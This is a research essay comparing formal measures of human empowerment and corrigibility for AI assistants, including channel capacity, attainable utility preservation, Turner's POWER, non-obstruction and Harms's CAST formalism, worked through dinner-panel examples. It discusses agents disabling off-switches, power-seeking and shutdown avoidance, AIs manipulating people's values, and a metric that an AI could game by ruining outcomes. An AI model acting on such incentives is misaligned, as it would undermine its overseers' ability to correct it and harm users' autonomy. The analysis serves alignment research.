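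Some experimental evidence supports this. Cannell describes a grid world in which Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to keep another agent's options open, using the number of reachable states as a stand-in for capacity. The assistant didn't know that there was a large reward at the end of a narrow tunnel. When it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the tunnel to keep the other agent out of a place with few options, but it got out of the way when it planned further ahead.

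A capacity maximiser also has reason to avoid death, which reduces capacity to zero. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) adds that the maximiser should avoid anything likely to narrow its future options, and that maximising short-term capacity will generally require different actions from maximising long-term capacity.

Cannell's argument works in one version of the panels example. Suppose the person has a fatal peanut allergy, one of the four meals contains peanuts, and the kitchen picks a meal at random each night unless the meal panel is connected. With the light panel connected, the person eats an average of four dinners, including the fatal one, and the lights yield about 40 bits. The meal panel offers three safe meals, or 1.58 bits a night, so its total passes that of the lights in less than a month. An assistant that looks one night ahead therefore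 connects the lights, while one that looks a year ahead connects the meals.

Without the allergy, the long horizon makes the problem worse. The meals provide 2 bits a night and the lights 10, so after 30 nights the totals are 60 and 300. Looking further ahead helps only when the trivial choice uses up something the person will need for later choices. Money raises capacity because it can buy many different outcomes, but many of those are trivial too. Cannell may well be right that a capacity maximiser would help people get rich, but his argument doesn't show that it would then help them spend the money on dinner instead of more lights.

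Several readers of the post worried about how the AI would treat people spending their power. Charlie Steiner compared people's values to rivers and power to the ocean. Too many rivers lead to the ocean, he wrote, and being there "means forgetting where you started". He argued that an AI that only wants someone to be powerful would oppose their using that power, since that might use it up, and would want to persuade or rewrite them into wanting power for its own sake. Cannell replied that the AI would have to preserve the person's identity, and that a superhuman AI could get wealth for them more easily by itself than by changing them. That may remove the motive to turn people into better earners, but not the motive to stop them from spending. Steiner answered that the AI would treat identity as a constraint to satisfy while still trying to erase the effect of the person's goals.

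Another reader pointed out that people often want to commit themselves to something, like tourists who take a submarine trip or protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The reader also cited the lunar lander that hovered instead of landing when Du and colleagues gave human capacity too much weight. Cannell again blamed the short horizon, because a lander with limited fuel and years of work ahead would keep more options open by landing. This is plausible, but the reader replied that a horizon can also be too long, in which case the AI never lets anyone spend their savings. Nobody in the discussion had a rule for choosing the length.

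JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if someone decided, after 500 good years, that they wanted to die. Cannell accepted that an AI working only for that person's power would oppose that choice. He later argued that this counted in favour of the idea, because any properly aligned AI would prevent suicide. Another reader objected that several countries allow euthanasia. Capacity does not take into account the person's reasons for wanting to die.

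In his replies, Cannell concedes that he would use capacity only for the long-term part of what people value and learn the short-term part from people directly, which is why the title says "almost". He thinks the short-term part is easier to learn. His example of a pure conflict between enjoyment and power is an expensive meal eaten at home alone, so even on his account, capacity is the wrong measure for the meal panel.

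### Choosing which outcomes count

A more direct repair is to leave the trivial variables out, for example with a filter that keeps dinner and drops the lights.

Two general rules for choosing which variables to count both have problems. The first counts only what the person can sense, which fails if the locked room has a window. Cannell also points out that an agent can score very well under this rule without affecting the world much. A mirror, for example, gives a person a lot of influence over what they see. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever someone types would score almost as high as possible. Ten random letters typed and repeated would carry 47 bits, compared with 2 for choosing dinner. Cannell therefore prefers to count the state of the world, but that rule counts the hidden lights again.

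Without a general rule, a designer has to decide what matters, and naming the right variables isn't enough, because even dinner has trivial details. If the kitchen let people place a sprig of parsley at any of 1,024 points on the plate, that choice would count for 10 bits, as much as the lights. To avoid this, the designer has to treat two plates of soup as the same outcome wherever the parsley is. The formula then counts only outcomes worth telling apart, which is very close to counting goals.

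So the designer still needs to know something about people's values, but less than a full account of their preferences. The designer needs to know that people care which meal they get, but not which one they like best. For a robot with a narrow job, like fetching things in a kitchen, that is probably manageable. It is much harder for a general assistant, which would need a list of everything that might matter to the people it serves. If the list leaves out something they care about, the assistant gains nothing by protecting it.

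Even a good list would leave out how much each thing matters. If people care slightly about the colour of their napkin and a great deal about dinner, a choice of eight colours still has a capacity of 3 bits, while a choice of four meals has only 2. The capacity for meals is still 2 bits if the person presses a button with their eyes closed, or if the panel reliably serves them the wrong meal.

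## What changes when attainable value is averaged over possible goals?

When attainable value is averaged over possible goals, a choice raises the average only if it matters to some of those goals, so trivial choices may add nothing. But if the goals include preferences about hidden lights, choices about those lights can raise the average too.

The basic quantity is attainable utility, the value an agent could achieve from a situation for one goal. In the notation above, it is the optimal value V⋆(*s*) for a particular reward function R. Someone at the meal panel can attain a lot if their goal is curry, and very little if it is a sandwich that isn't on the menu. Researchers first used these numbers to describe the power of AI systems, mostly because they wanted to limit that power.

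### Keeping an AI's own abilities steady

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the risk that designers will give an AI the wrong reward function. The designers can correct the mistake later, but by then the AI may have done permanent damage. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including any the designers forgot to mention. The paper therefore proposes that an AI should do its job while keeping its ability to achieve various other goals roughly unchanged.

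The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the value the AI could attain for Rᵢ if it took action *a* now and then did its best for that goal. The penalty for an action compares it with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The AI then maximises its ordinary reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

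R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

AUP stands for attainable utility preservation, and λ sets how cautious the AI is. The scale is the total that the AI could attain for the auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. Suppose it could attain 10 for one auxiliary goal and 6 for another. Breaking a vase would leave the first at 10 and reduce the second to 2. The penalty is 4 and the scale is 16, so with λ at 0.67, the paper's default, breaking the vase lowers the AI's reward by about 0.17.

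The auxiliary goals could be arbitrary. In the experiments, each one gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues used 30 goals by default but found that five were enough. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

One of the five small grid worlds had an off-switch. The AI earned a reward for reaching a goal square, but it would be shut down before getting there unless it disabled the switch within two steps. An ordinary learning agent disabled the switch, while the AUP agent left it alone. This result depended on the absolute value in the AUP penalty, which makes the penalty count gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that avoids shutdown can achieve more for almost any goal than one that does nothing, so disabling the switch was penalised. A version that penalised only losses disabled the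 switch. So did a version that compared the action with doing nothing for a single step, because an AI that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines relative reachability, which averages how much harder each state has become to reach, regardless of the state's value. By this measure, losing access to 1,023 light patterns is far worse than losing access to 3 meals. Attainable utility includes relative reachability as a special case, with one auxiliary goal per state, but it also allows goals for which all the light patterns are worth the same.

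λ is hard to set. When it was above 1, the agents never went to the goal square, because reaching it ended the episode and left them unable to achieve anything else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists among the method's limitations that it has no principled way to set λ, needs a lot of computation to find optimal values for every auxiliary goal, and lacks formal guarantees. The paper proposes adjusting λ while the system runs.

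### From many goals to one number

POWER turns attainable utility into a single score by averaging it over a goal distribution. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, gave the first definition, and the final version appeared in 2021, with four co-authors, as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The formula is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V⋆(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where E averages over reward functions drawn from the goal distribution. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't do anything about that. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a per-step average. If an agent receives *x* at every later step, the total is γ*x*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *x* again.

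Suppose each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If an agent can choose among *N* states and stay in the one it picks, its POWER is the expected value of the best of *N* random numbers. The chance that all *N* are below *x* is *x*^*N*, so the expected maximum is

∫₀¹ (1 − *x*^*N*) d*x* = *N*/(*N* + 1)

An agent with only one option has no control and scores 1/2, the lowest possible score. With two options the score is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

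Delay lowers the averaged score. Suppose someone can either choose between two meals now, or wait one step and choose among three. Choosing now scores 2/3. Waiting scores (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, where γ is the discount factor, and this is higher only if γ is above 2/3. Channel capacity instead changes abruptly with the number of steps counted. Over one step, it is 1 bit for choosing now and 0 bits for waiting, while over two steps it is 1 bit and 1.58 bits.

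### Turner's comparison with channel capacity

This reliance on an arbitrary number of steps is the main objection to capacity in both versions of the POWER paper. One example is an environment where the capacity depends on whether *n* is odd or even. With dinners, that could be a person who picks one of four meals at every odd step and faces an empty table at every even one. The capacity alternates between 2 bits and 0, so it does not converge as *n* grows. POWER does converge, and for a very patient person with independent uniform values for the meals and the empty table, it is the average of 4/5 and 1/2, or 0.65.

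A second example compares two environments that have equal capacity at every horizon, although one offers more control. Two restaurants each serve two starters and two main courses. Customers choose each course separately in the first restaurant, while each starter comes with its own main course in the second. If the state records only the dish on the table, capacity is 1 bit after the first course and 1 bit after the second in both restaurants. But if the four dishes have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a customer who maximizes total value gets an average of 0.67 per course in the first restaurant and 0.62 in the second.

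The 2019 version reports that adding up the capacities for every horizon, with later ones discounted, still doesn't separate the two cases. The 2021 version says capacity might handle them if it counted whole trajectories, but argues for POWER because POWER is already defined in terms of optimal value. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the comparison. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a form of capacity that does count whole trajectories, and it gives the first restaurant 2 bits and the second 1 bit. So these examples are good arguments against the 2005 definition, but not against capacity in general. They also concern when a choice takes effect rather than whether anybody cares about it.

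In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues separately object that capacity is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They were rejecting an earlier suggestion that an AI could avoid side effects by keeping its own capacity low. The objection doesn't apply to duplicate buttons, which leave capacity unchanged. It is fairer when the encoding determines how much an agent can do in one step, because that changes how much the agent can do in *n* steps.

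### What the theorem says

The POWER papers test the claim that AI agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with most goals. The 2019 theorem assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. It compares how much different future paths contribute to average attainable value, where each path contributes only through the goals for which it is the best path. If the paths through one next state contribute 100 times as much as the paths through another, and rewards are uniformly distributed, an optimal agent with a randomly drawn goal is at least 50 times as likely to go to the first state.

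The 2021 version drops the assumption that all states have the same reward distribution. If one situation offers a copy of every option available in another, and possibly more, then the first has at least as much POWER as the second for most goal distributions. "Most" here means that for any goal distribution, the inequality holds in at least half of all the possible ways to shuffle which states get which rewards. A related theorem shows that the optimal policies of very patient agents tend to lead to the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with just one outcome, so most goals favour avoiding it.

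Moving to the state with more POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, but north-east is optimal for two-thirds of the goals. An agent that knows what it wants may have a more direct route to it and not need to gain other options first. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea that power is useful for many goals has some truth, but may not predict much because options can't always be ranked by power.

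### From the AI's power to the principal's

Heitzig and Potham point out that attainable utility preservation and relative reachability both measure what the AI could do, and so limit what it forecloses from its own point of view. A robot that locks someone out of the kitchen and keeps the key can still cook anything it could before, so it incurs little or no penalty.

To measure a principal's power instead, V⋆ has to be the best that the *person* could do, given how the assistant behaves. The maximum ranges over the person's policies, and the assistant's policy becomes part of the environment. The sign changes as well. An increase in an AI's abilities may be a warning, whereas an increase in the principal's is the purpose of the assistant, so the absolute value in the AUP penalty no longer makes sense. (An assistant that maximised POWER might also never let the person spend any of it.)

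The goal distribution is harder to carry over to people. Turner treated all states alike because the theorem was meant to cover agents whose goals nobody had specified. The 2019 paper also says it couldn't prove much of interest without this assumption, because a suitably chosen distribution could make almost any action look useful. The assumption is sensible for studying unknown AI systems, but when applied to a person sitting down to dinner, it ignores what we know about how much they care about the food.

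If a distribution treats all meals alike, any single meal the assistant picks for the person is worth 1/2 on average, so the assistant gains nothing by choosing for them. With other distributions, it might. If the kitchen could serve a fifth dish that everyone values at 0.9, serving it to everybody would score higher than letting people choose among four ordinary meals, which is worth 0.8. People may well be better off with the fifth dish, but the score no longer measures only their power.

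### The panels again

Assume that the result of the press lasts, so that POWER is the expected value of the best outcome the person can bring about. Suppose also that each of the four meals has a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and that the lights don't matter. Connecting the meal panel then gives a POWER of 4/5. With the light panel connected, the person gets whatever meal the kitchen chose beforehand, which is worth 1/2 on average. The assistant therefore connects the meal panel, and adding more lights doesn't change its choice.

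If every complete outcome has its own independent value, soup with one pattern of lights and soup with another are as different as soup and curry. The meal panel still leads to four outcomes and scores 4/5. The light panel leads to 1,024 outcomes and scores 1024/1025, or about 0.999, so the assistant connects the lights.

| Goal distribution | Meal panel | Light panel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values for meals only | 0.800 | 0.500 |
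| Independent values for every complete outcome | 0.800 | 0.999 |

The same thing happens with the four rooms and seven switches. If every state has an independent value, then for a very patient person with unlimited time, the working doors score 5/6, since the person can stay in any room or in the hub, and the board scores 128/129. If only the person's location matters, the doors still score 5/6 but the board drops to 1/2.

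Averaging over goals removes the reward for trivial choices only if the goal distribution gives no weight to goals that depend on them. The formula does not identify which choices are trivial, and choosing the distribution is a separate problem.

The 2021 theorem does not help either, because it favours the light panel. That panel offers a copy of the meal panel's four options and many more, so it has at least as much POWER for most goal distributions, in the theorem's sense of "most". There are 4,096 complete outcomes, and if only meals matter, 1,024 of them share each of the four values. If those values are shuffled at random over the outcomes, the light panel can almost certainly still reach all four, while the meal panel can do so only about 9% of the time. The light panel therefore does at least as well in nearly every shuffle. One of the rare exceptions is the arrangement that matters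 to the person at the panels, in which value depends only on the meal.

### How much the lights can gain

Even with a poor goal distribution, POWER behaves differently from capacity when the number of options grows. Going from 1,024 patterns to 2,048 adds one bit of capacity but raises average attainable value only from 0.9990 to 0.9995. The increase is small because a person uses only the best option, and the best of a thousand is already close to perfect.

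This matters when a goal distribution gives trivial things some weight but not too much. Suppose an outcome's value is *w* times the value of the meal plus (1 − *w*) times the value of the pattern, with all of these values independent and uniform. The two panels then score

meal panel: 0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

light panel: 0.5*w* + 0.999(1 − *w*)

The meal panel scores higher than the lights if *w* is above about 0.62, and if *w* is above 0.625, it does so however many lights there are. So a designer doesn't have to remove every trivial preference from the distribution to keep the lights from outranking the meals, whereas capacity doesn't offer this protection.

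However, the protection depends on values having an upper limit. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in which most outcomes are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The expected best of *N* outcomes is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which is 2.08 for 4 outcomes and 7.51 for 1,024. Each further doubling of *N* adds about 0.69, so the average grows roughly linearly with the number of bits. Turner requires rewards to be bounded, which rules out this exact case. But if the bound is very high and few outcomes come near it, the average can still keep rising over a wide range of *N*.

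### A person who doesn't play optimally

Because POWER is built on V⋆, it doesn't depend on what the person really does. With values over meals only, the results on the meal panel are:

| How the person presses | POWER | Average value they get |
|---|---|---|
| Always the meal they value most | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random half the time | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Always at random | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Always the soup button, whatever they value | 0.80 | 0.50 |

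A person who presses buttons at random gets no more from the meal panel than from the light panel, but the assistant still earns 0.80 for connecting it. When the person always wants soup, POWER is a better measure than realised information, because the assistant gains nothing by removing the button labels. But since adding labels doesn't raise POWER either, an assistant that maximised it would value an unlabelled panel, or one with instructions in a language the person can't read, as highly as one the person could use perfectly.

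The 2021 paper acknowledges the problem in an appendix. Its informal example, picking the winning lottery ticket, is much like Cannell's cryptocurrency example. The formal example has 10^(10^10) possible actions, half of which lead left and half right. The left has two outcomes, each reached by half the actions. The right has three, but two of them each require one specific action, and every other action leads to the third. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has to search by trial and error will almost never find the two special actions, so in practice it gets 1/2 on the right and is better off on the left.

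Turner and co-authors propose a variant that replaces the optimal policy with a function called "pol", which takes a reward function and returns, roughly, the best policy the agent knows about. If the agent behaves randomly whatever its goal, it scores the average reward, 1/2, from the starting point. If it knows how to reach everything except the two hidden outcomes, it scores 3/4, and if it knows everything, it scores 5/6. The agent can therefore gain power by learning, without any change in its surroundings.

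The right-hand column of the table shows the results of applying this variant to a principal. The assistant does not increase its score by connecting the meal panel to someone who presses at random, but it can raise the score from 0.50 to 0.80 by labelling the buttons. The variant would still favour the lights if the goal distribution gave every pattern its own value and the person could find the pattern they wanted. It also requires someone to write down "pol" for a real person, which means specifying what that person would do for every goal in the distribution, even though they have never had most of those goals and nobody has seen them pursue them.

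## What if power means getting what one would have wanted under other values?

Under this definition, an assistant has to let people use their options, so it can't earn a high score by keeping those options open forever. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem for POWER, the average attainable value over a goal distribution. He pointed out that an AI that simply maximised human POWER would never let people use it, so they wouldn't really have any power.

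Suppose someone holds a voucher for one of four meals. The meals have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and going without dinner is worth 0. The best of the four is worth 0.8 on average, so holding the voucher scores 0.8. Once the person swaps it for soup, they can have only soup, which is worth 0.5 on average across the goal distribution. An assistant that scores each state separately will treat the swap as a loss of 0.3 and prevent it. It will do the same the next night, and the person will go hungry while still scoring 0.8. The score is wrong because it is calculated as if the person could use the voucher, when the assistant prevents them from using it.

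Ngo suggested measuring how well the person would do, on average, if their goal had come from a chosen distribution. For each goal *g*, imagine that the person has that goal and acts on it, keep the assistant's policy the same, and follow events to the end:

power(*s*) = E[V_*g*(*s*)]

V_*g*(*s*) is the value the person gets, judged by *g*, when they follow the policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*), and E averages over the goals. If the assistant blocks every purchase, the person gets nothing whichever meal they would have wanted, and the average is 0. If it lets purchases through, the average is 0.8. An assistant that maximises this number would also have some reason to stop people from ruining their chances, such as by accidentally burning the voucher. Ngo expected the balance between freedom and protection to depend on the goal distribution. He hoped the details wouldn't matter too much, especially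 if the AI picked at random from among the better actions instead of maximising the number outright.

Another advantage of the average is that it always gives the AI a reason to stay responsive to the person. An AI that tries to infer someone's goal may become so sure of the answer that it stops listening to them, whereas Ngo's measure keeps the other goals in the average whatever the evidence about the person's real goal.

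Ngo himself doubted that the hypothetical worlds were clear enough to use. A world where people valued paperclips instead of love would seem bizarre to anyone who knows a little about evolution, and the question of what an AI would do there may have no sensible answer. Or the AI might notice that it was in a strange hypothetical and behave accordingly. One could instead treat the new goal as an intervention that changes only what the person wants. But then the AI's best policy is something like waiting for somebody's goals to change suddenly and inexplicably, then working hard for the new goal. In the real world, where that doesn't happen, the AI would have no reason to do anything useful.

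His partial answer was that to think of someone as having goals, we must already be able to imagine them pursuing different ones. That seems right for food preferences, since we can easily say what a person who likes soup would do if they preferred curry. It's much harder to say what a parent would do if they cared only about paperclips.

A reader replied that an AI could hand someone a "control panel of the universe" that they weren't clever enough to operate. Ngo wasn't very worried, because any sensible model of a person has to include the limits of their intelligence. Under such a model, the person would fail at nearly every goal they might have had, so the control panel would score badly.

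### Comparing the AI on with the AI off

Alex Turner has proposed a stricter comparison, which he calls non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on leaves the person no worse off for any of them:

V_*g*(on) ≥ V_*g*(off) for every goal *g* in the set

Each side is the value the person would get if they had goal *g* and pursued it as well as they actually could. In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI chooses for them, and it can also pick pancakes. An AI that picks pancakes obstructs anyone who prefers either of the other outcomes, and one that picks donuts obstructs anyone who prefers dogs. Any fixed choice obstructs people with some goals, because the person's policy depends on what they want and the AI's doesn't. The AI can avoid obstructing people by leaving the choice with them,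 or by asking what they want each time and doing it.

Ngo's average lets gains on some goals make up for losses on others. If an AI made someone slightly better off for 99 goals and much worse off for one, the average could rise, but the AI would still be obstructive. An AI that is non-obstructive for a set of goals can't lower the average under any distribution over that set.

In the two-panel example, if the meal panel is already connected, an assistant that moves the cable to the light panel obstructs everyone whose favourite isn't the meal the kitchen had planned. If neither panel is connected, the assistant can connect the light panel without obstructing anyone, because nobody's dinner gets worse. So non-obstruction is a minimum standard, and an assistant also needs a way to choose among the actions that meet it.

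Non-obstruction can also be a very low standard if things would have gone badly with the AI off. Turner acknowledges that if another AI was about to kill everyone, an AI that killed everyone first would count as non-obstructive. He offers the definition as a way of thinking about what people want from AI systems, not as a design for one.

### Harms: getting it through one's own actions

Ngo's average and non-obstruction depend on whether people would get what they want, but not on how. In June 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a measure of whether people get what they want through their own actions, in a series of posts that begins with *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024).

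When outcomes depend only on what the person does, we can define power by separately drawing two sets of values, *v* and *v′*, from a fixed distribution Q. The person chooses an action once with *v* and once with *v′*, and we score both results according to *v*. Power is the average of the first score minus the average of the second. It measures how much a person benefits from choosing by their own values rather than someone else's.

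Harms illustrates this with a queen called Alice and her dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. Her servants are unreliable, and bring what she ordered only 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. So she gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the others 17.75% of the time, which is worth

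0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

If random values determined the order, each food would be equally likely to arrive, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3. Alice's power for this set of values is the difference, about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, the first number rises to 70 and her power to about 56.7. The full measure averages this difference over all the values Alice might have had.

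Now suppose the servants ignore Alice's orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite food, so she eats pizza every night. Ngo's average would be as high as possible, because Alice would get her favourite under any values. But her orders make no difference, and Harms wanted his measure to give her no power. An earlier version of it compared her action with doing nothing. That didn't work, because an AI could watch her body language, wait for her to do anything at all, and then give her what she wanted.

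His solution was to separate the values that choose the action from the values that show in everything else about the person. Write D(*a*, *v′*) for the outcome when someone whose real values are *v′* takes action *a*. If *a* is the action that *v* would choose and *a′* is the action that *v′* would choose, the full definition is

power = E[*v*(D(*a*, *v′*))] − E[*v*(D(*a′*, *v′*))]

In both terms, *v* judges the outcome and *v′* shows on the person's face. The terms differ only in which set of values chose the action. Harms describes the first term as a test of whether the world would still look good if a good action had been a mistake. When the servants look only at Alice's face, they bring the favourite food of *v′* in both terms, so the terms are equal and her power is 0.

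Whether 0 is the right answer is debatable, since most people would be happy to have servants like these. But if they misread Alice's face one evening, she can't do anything about it, even by ordering again.

### Scoring the panels

Each of the four meals again has an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the lights have no value. Someone at the meal panel who presses the button for their favourite gets a meal worth 0.8 on average. If they chose the button using other random values, the meal would be worth 0.5 on average under their actual values, so their power is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With the light panel connected, they get the kitchen's meal whichever button they press, so both averages are 0.5 and their power is 0, however many lights there are.

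Pressing at random on the meal panel also scores 0. If the person's action doesn't depend on their values, *a* and *a′* have the same probabilities, and so do the resulting outcomes, so the two terms are equal whatever the buttons do. This also applies to a person who always presses the soup button, or who twitches. Someone who presses at random half the time scores 0.15.

A reader asked Harms why an AI that found pizza easiest to make wouldn't just get Alice to order pizza every night. He answered that her power would be 0, because she'd place the same order whatever she valued. An assistant raises people's power by making their actions depend more on their values, for example by helping them put what they want into words. On the meal panel, labelling the buttons for someone who has been pressing at random would raise their power from 0 to 0.3.

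Suppose instead that someone rewires the panel without telling the person, so that each button brings the next button's meal. The person gets one of the three meals they like less, worth 0.4 on average, and their power is −0.1.

The subtraction also solves a problem with plain averages, which give a higher score to serving everybody the popular fifth dish than to letting them choose among the four ordinary meals. Under Harms's definition, serving everybody the fifth dish scores zero, because people get the same dish whichever values they use to choose a button.

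The light panel's result depends on Q, as it did for POWER. If every complete outcome has its own independent value, and the person can find the pattern they like best, the light panel scores 0.499 and the meal panel still scores 0.3.

### Why the values have to be fixed in advance

Harms explains why *v* and *v′* should not be drawn from the values that people are likely to have. If the AI knew exactly what someone valued, *v* and *v′* would always be the same, the two terms would be equal, and the person would count as having no power over anything. The AI could then raise the score by making the person's values less predictable. At the meal panel, a person whose tastes never changed would score 0, but could score 0.3 if the assistant scrambled their tastes every morning.

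Fixing Q in advance removes this incentive, because the AI can't change Q by changing people. Harms proposed one possible distribution, which gives more weight to simpler sets of values.

### An AI with corrigibility as its only goal

Harms wanted a measure of power as part of a definition of corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction. *0. CAST* argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, and Potham and Harms repeated the proposal in 2025.

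The AI has only one goal because any other goal can give it a motive to resist correction. Suppose an AI earns a point for each paperclip it makes, unless somebody presses its stop button, in which case it earns 100 points for shutting down. It would score higher by encasing the button in concrete if it could make trillions of paperclips, or by pressing the button itself if paperclips were hard to make. One can adjust the points so that the AI doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, but then it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, and it may still manipulate people to get more paperclips. An AI that wants only to be correctable has no other goal to protect, and it does other useful work because its principal asks for it.

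The definition gives the right answer in a simple version of the stop-button problem, in which the AI acts, the person acts, and then the AI responds. Even if the AI is almost certain that the person will want it to shut down, it doesn't shut down straight away, because then it couldn't respond if they asked for something else. It leaves the button working, waits, and shuts down if the person presses it.

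The definition does worse when there are many steps, and the problem that Ngo noticed comes back. If the AI gives equal weight to the person's power at every moment, it may refuse to spend resources now because the person might want them later. Evidence about what they will want doesn't help, since the measure uses Q and not the person's likely values. The equal weighting may also make the AI refuse to shut down, because that would deprive the person's future self of an obedient assistant. Harms suggested giving much more weight to the present, but didn't work out how much.

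Rewarding an AI only for human power also doesn't discourage it from changing what people value. With Q fixed, the AI gains nothing from brainwashing itself, but it would still reshape someone's values if that made them more powerful. Harms therefore multiplied the AI's gain in human power by a similarity factor, which is 1 if people's values are as likely as they would be had the AI done nothing, and falls towards 0 as those likelihoods diverge. He knew this was crude, because it penalises the AI for discussing the history of philosophy with someone or defending them against another manipulator. And if people would have replaced an idle AI with a different one that changed their values, the factor gives this AI a reason to make the same changes. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that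 the factor is even worse than Harms admits, because a plain fact can change what someone wants. He later allowed that this might be an overstatement. He doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between good advice and manipulation, since people's goals are already unsettled.

Even a perfectly corrigible AI would do whatever its principal wanted, good or bad. *0. CAST* calls such an AI "extremely vulnerable to misuse", and Harms would let a superintelligent one answer only to wise representatives. He also thinks it would be more prudent to stop developing more capable AI until the science catches up.

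Harms hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, but he has since become less confident. Two AI systems can be similarly corrigible but very different inside, so improving one may require building a new kind of system. Testing may not help for long. An engineer who stops an engine from making a strange noise can run it to check whether the fault is gone, but deploying a very capable AI to check whether it's safe could be disastrous.

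### How the subtraction fails

In November 2025, about seventeen months after publishing the definition, Harms reported that it had a disastrous flaw. *0. CAST* now carries a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

To see why, suppose that people's actions fully reveal the values that chose them, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. The AI's behaviour is then a function *f* with two inputs. The first is the person's real values, which the AI reads from their face or from anything else it knows about them. The second is the values that their action reveals. The definition becomes

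power = E[*v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v′*))]

Harms had expected the AI to maximise this by simply obeying. Doing what the action asked for makes the first term large. Making the second term small would also help, but in that term the AI sees only *v′*, so it can't tell which values *v* will be used to score the result and can't aim to make things bad for *v* in particular.

But the two inputs are always the same in the second term and almost always different in the first, so the AI can tell the terms apart. It can do what the human asks for when the inputs differ, but produce an outcome that is terrible under as many values as possible when they match. The first term stays high and the second becomes very low, which raises the score. If *v* and *v′* are the same, the two terms cancel, so ruining the outcome doesn't lower the score.

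In real life, people's actions usually do match their values. The inputs are the same, and the AI ruins everything.

The meal panel shows this. Suppose the kitchen can tell each person's favourite meal from their face, and can also burn dinner, which is worth 0 to everyone. It burns dinner if the order matches the face, and otherwise serves the order. In the first term, the order and the face come from different values and disagree three times out of four, so the term is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. In the second term they always agree, so people who order what they want always get a burnt dinner, and the term is 0. The power is 0.6, twice the figure for an honest kitchen.

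The subtraction can do harm even if the kitchen can't read faces. If the fifth dish, which everyone values at 0.9, is added to the panel as a fifth button, people get 0.918 on average, up from 0.8. But people with other values would often choose the same dish, so the subtracted term rises from 0.5 to 0.762, and power falls from 0.3 to about 0.156. An assistant that maximised this measure of power would take the most popular dish off the menu. Harms described a similar problem in 2024. He wrote that an AI could raise the score by making what suits one set of values worse for the others, and that he wasn't sure how much to worry about it.

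### Two patches

The simpler patch is to drop the subtracted term and keep only

power′ = E[*v*(D(*a*, *v′*))]

This removes the reward for making things worse, but serving everyone the fifth dish once again scores higher than letting them choose among the four ordinary meals. (Adding it to the panel scores higher still, so the assistant would do that if it could.) Harms worries that when a person's instructions are ambiguous, the AI would do whatever suits the most typical values. If most values favour having the AI gather power on the person's behalf, it might do so until the person makes themselves clear, though it would still have a reason to give them a good way to do that.

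The table compares the scores. Its first column shows Ngo's average, which is also what the person actually gets if their values come from the same distribution.

| Arrangement | Ngo's average | Harms's power | Without the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal panel, person presses for their favourite | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Meal panel, person presses at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Light panel | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
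| Fifth dish for everyone | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Panel with all five dishes | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Kitchen reads faces and ignores orders | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen burns dinner if order matches face | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The other patch keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, *v*\*, to show on the person's face in the second term:

power\* = E[*v*(D(*a*, *v′*))] − E[*v*(D(*a′*, *v*\*))]

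The action and the face now come from unrelated values in both terms, so the kitchen can't tell the terms apart by checking whether the action and face match. Burning dinner when they match scores 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225, less than the honest kitchen's 0.3. Harms objected that the new formula is more complicated, still has the minus sign, and no longer seems to capture what power means. The formula also still penalises adding the fifth dish.

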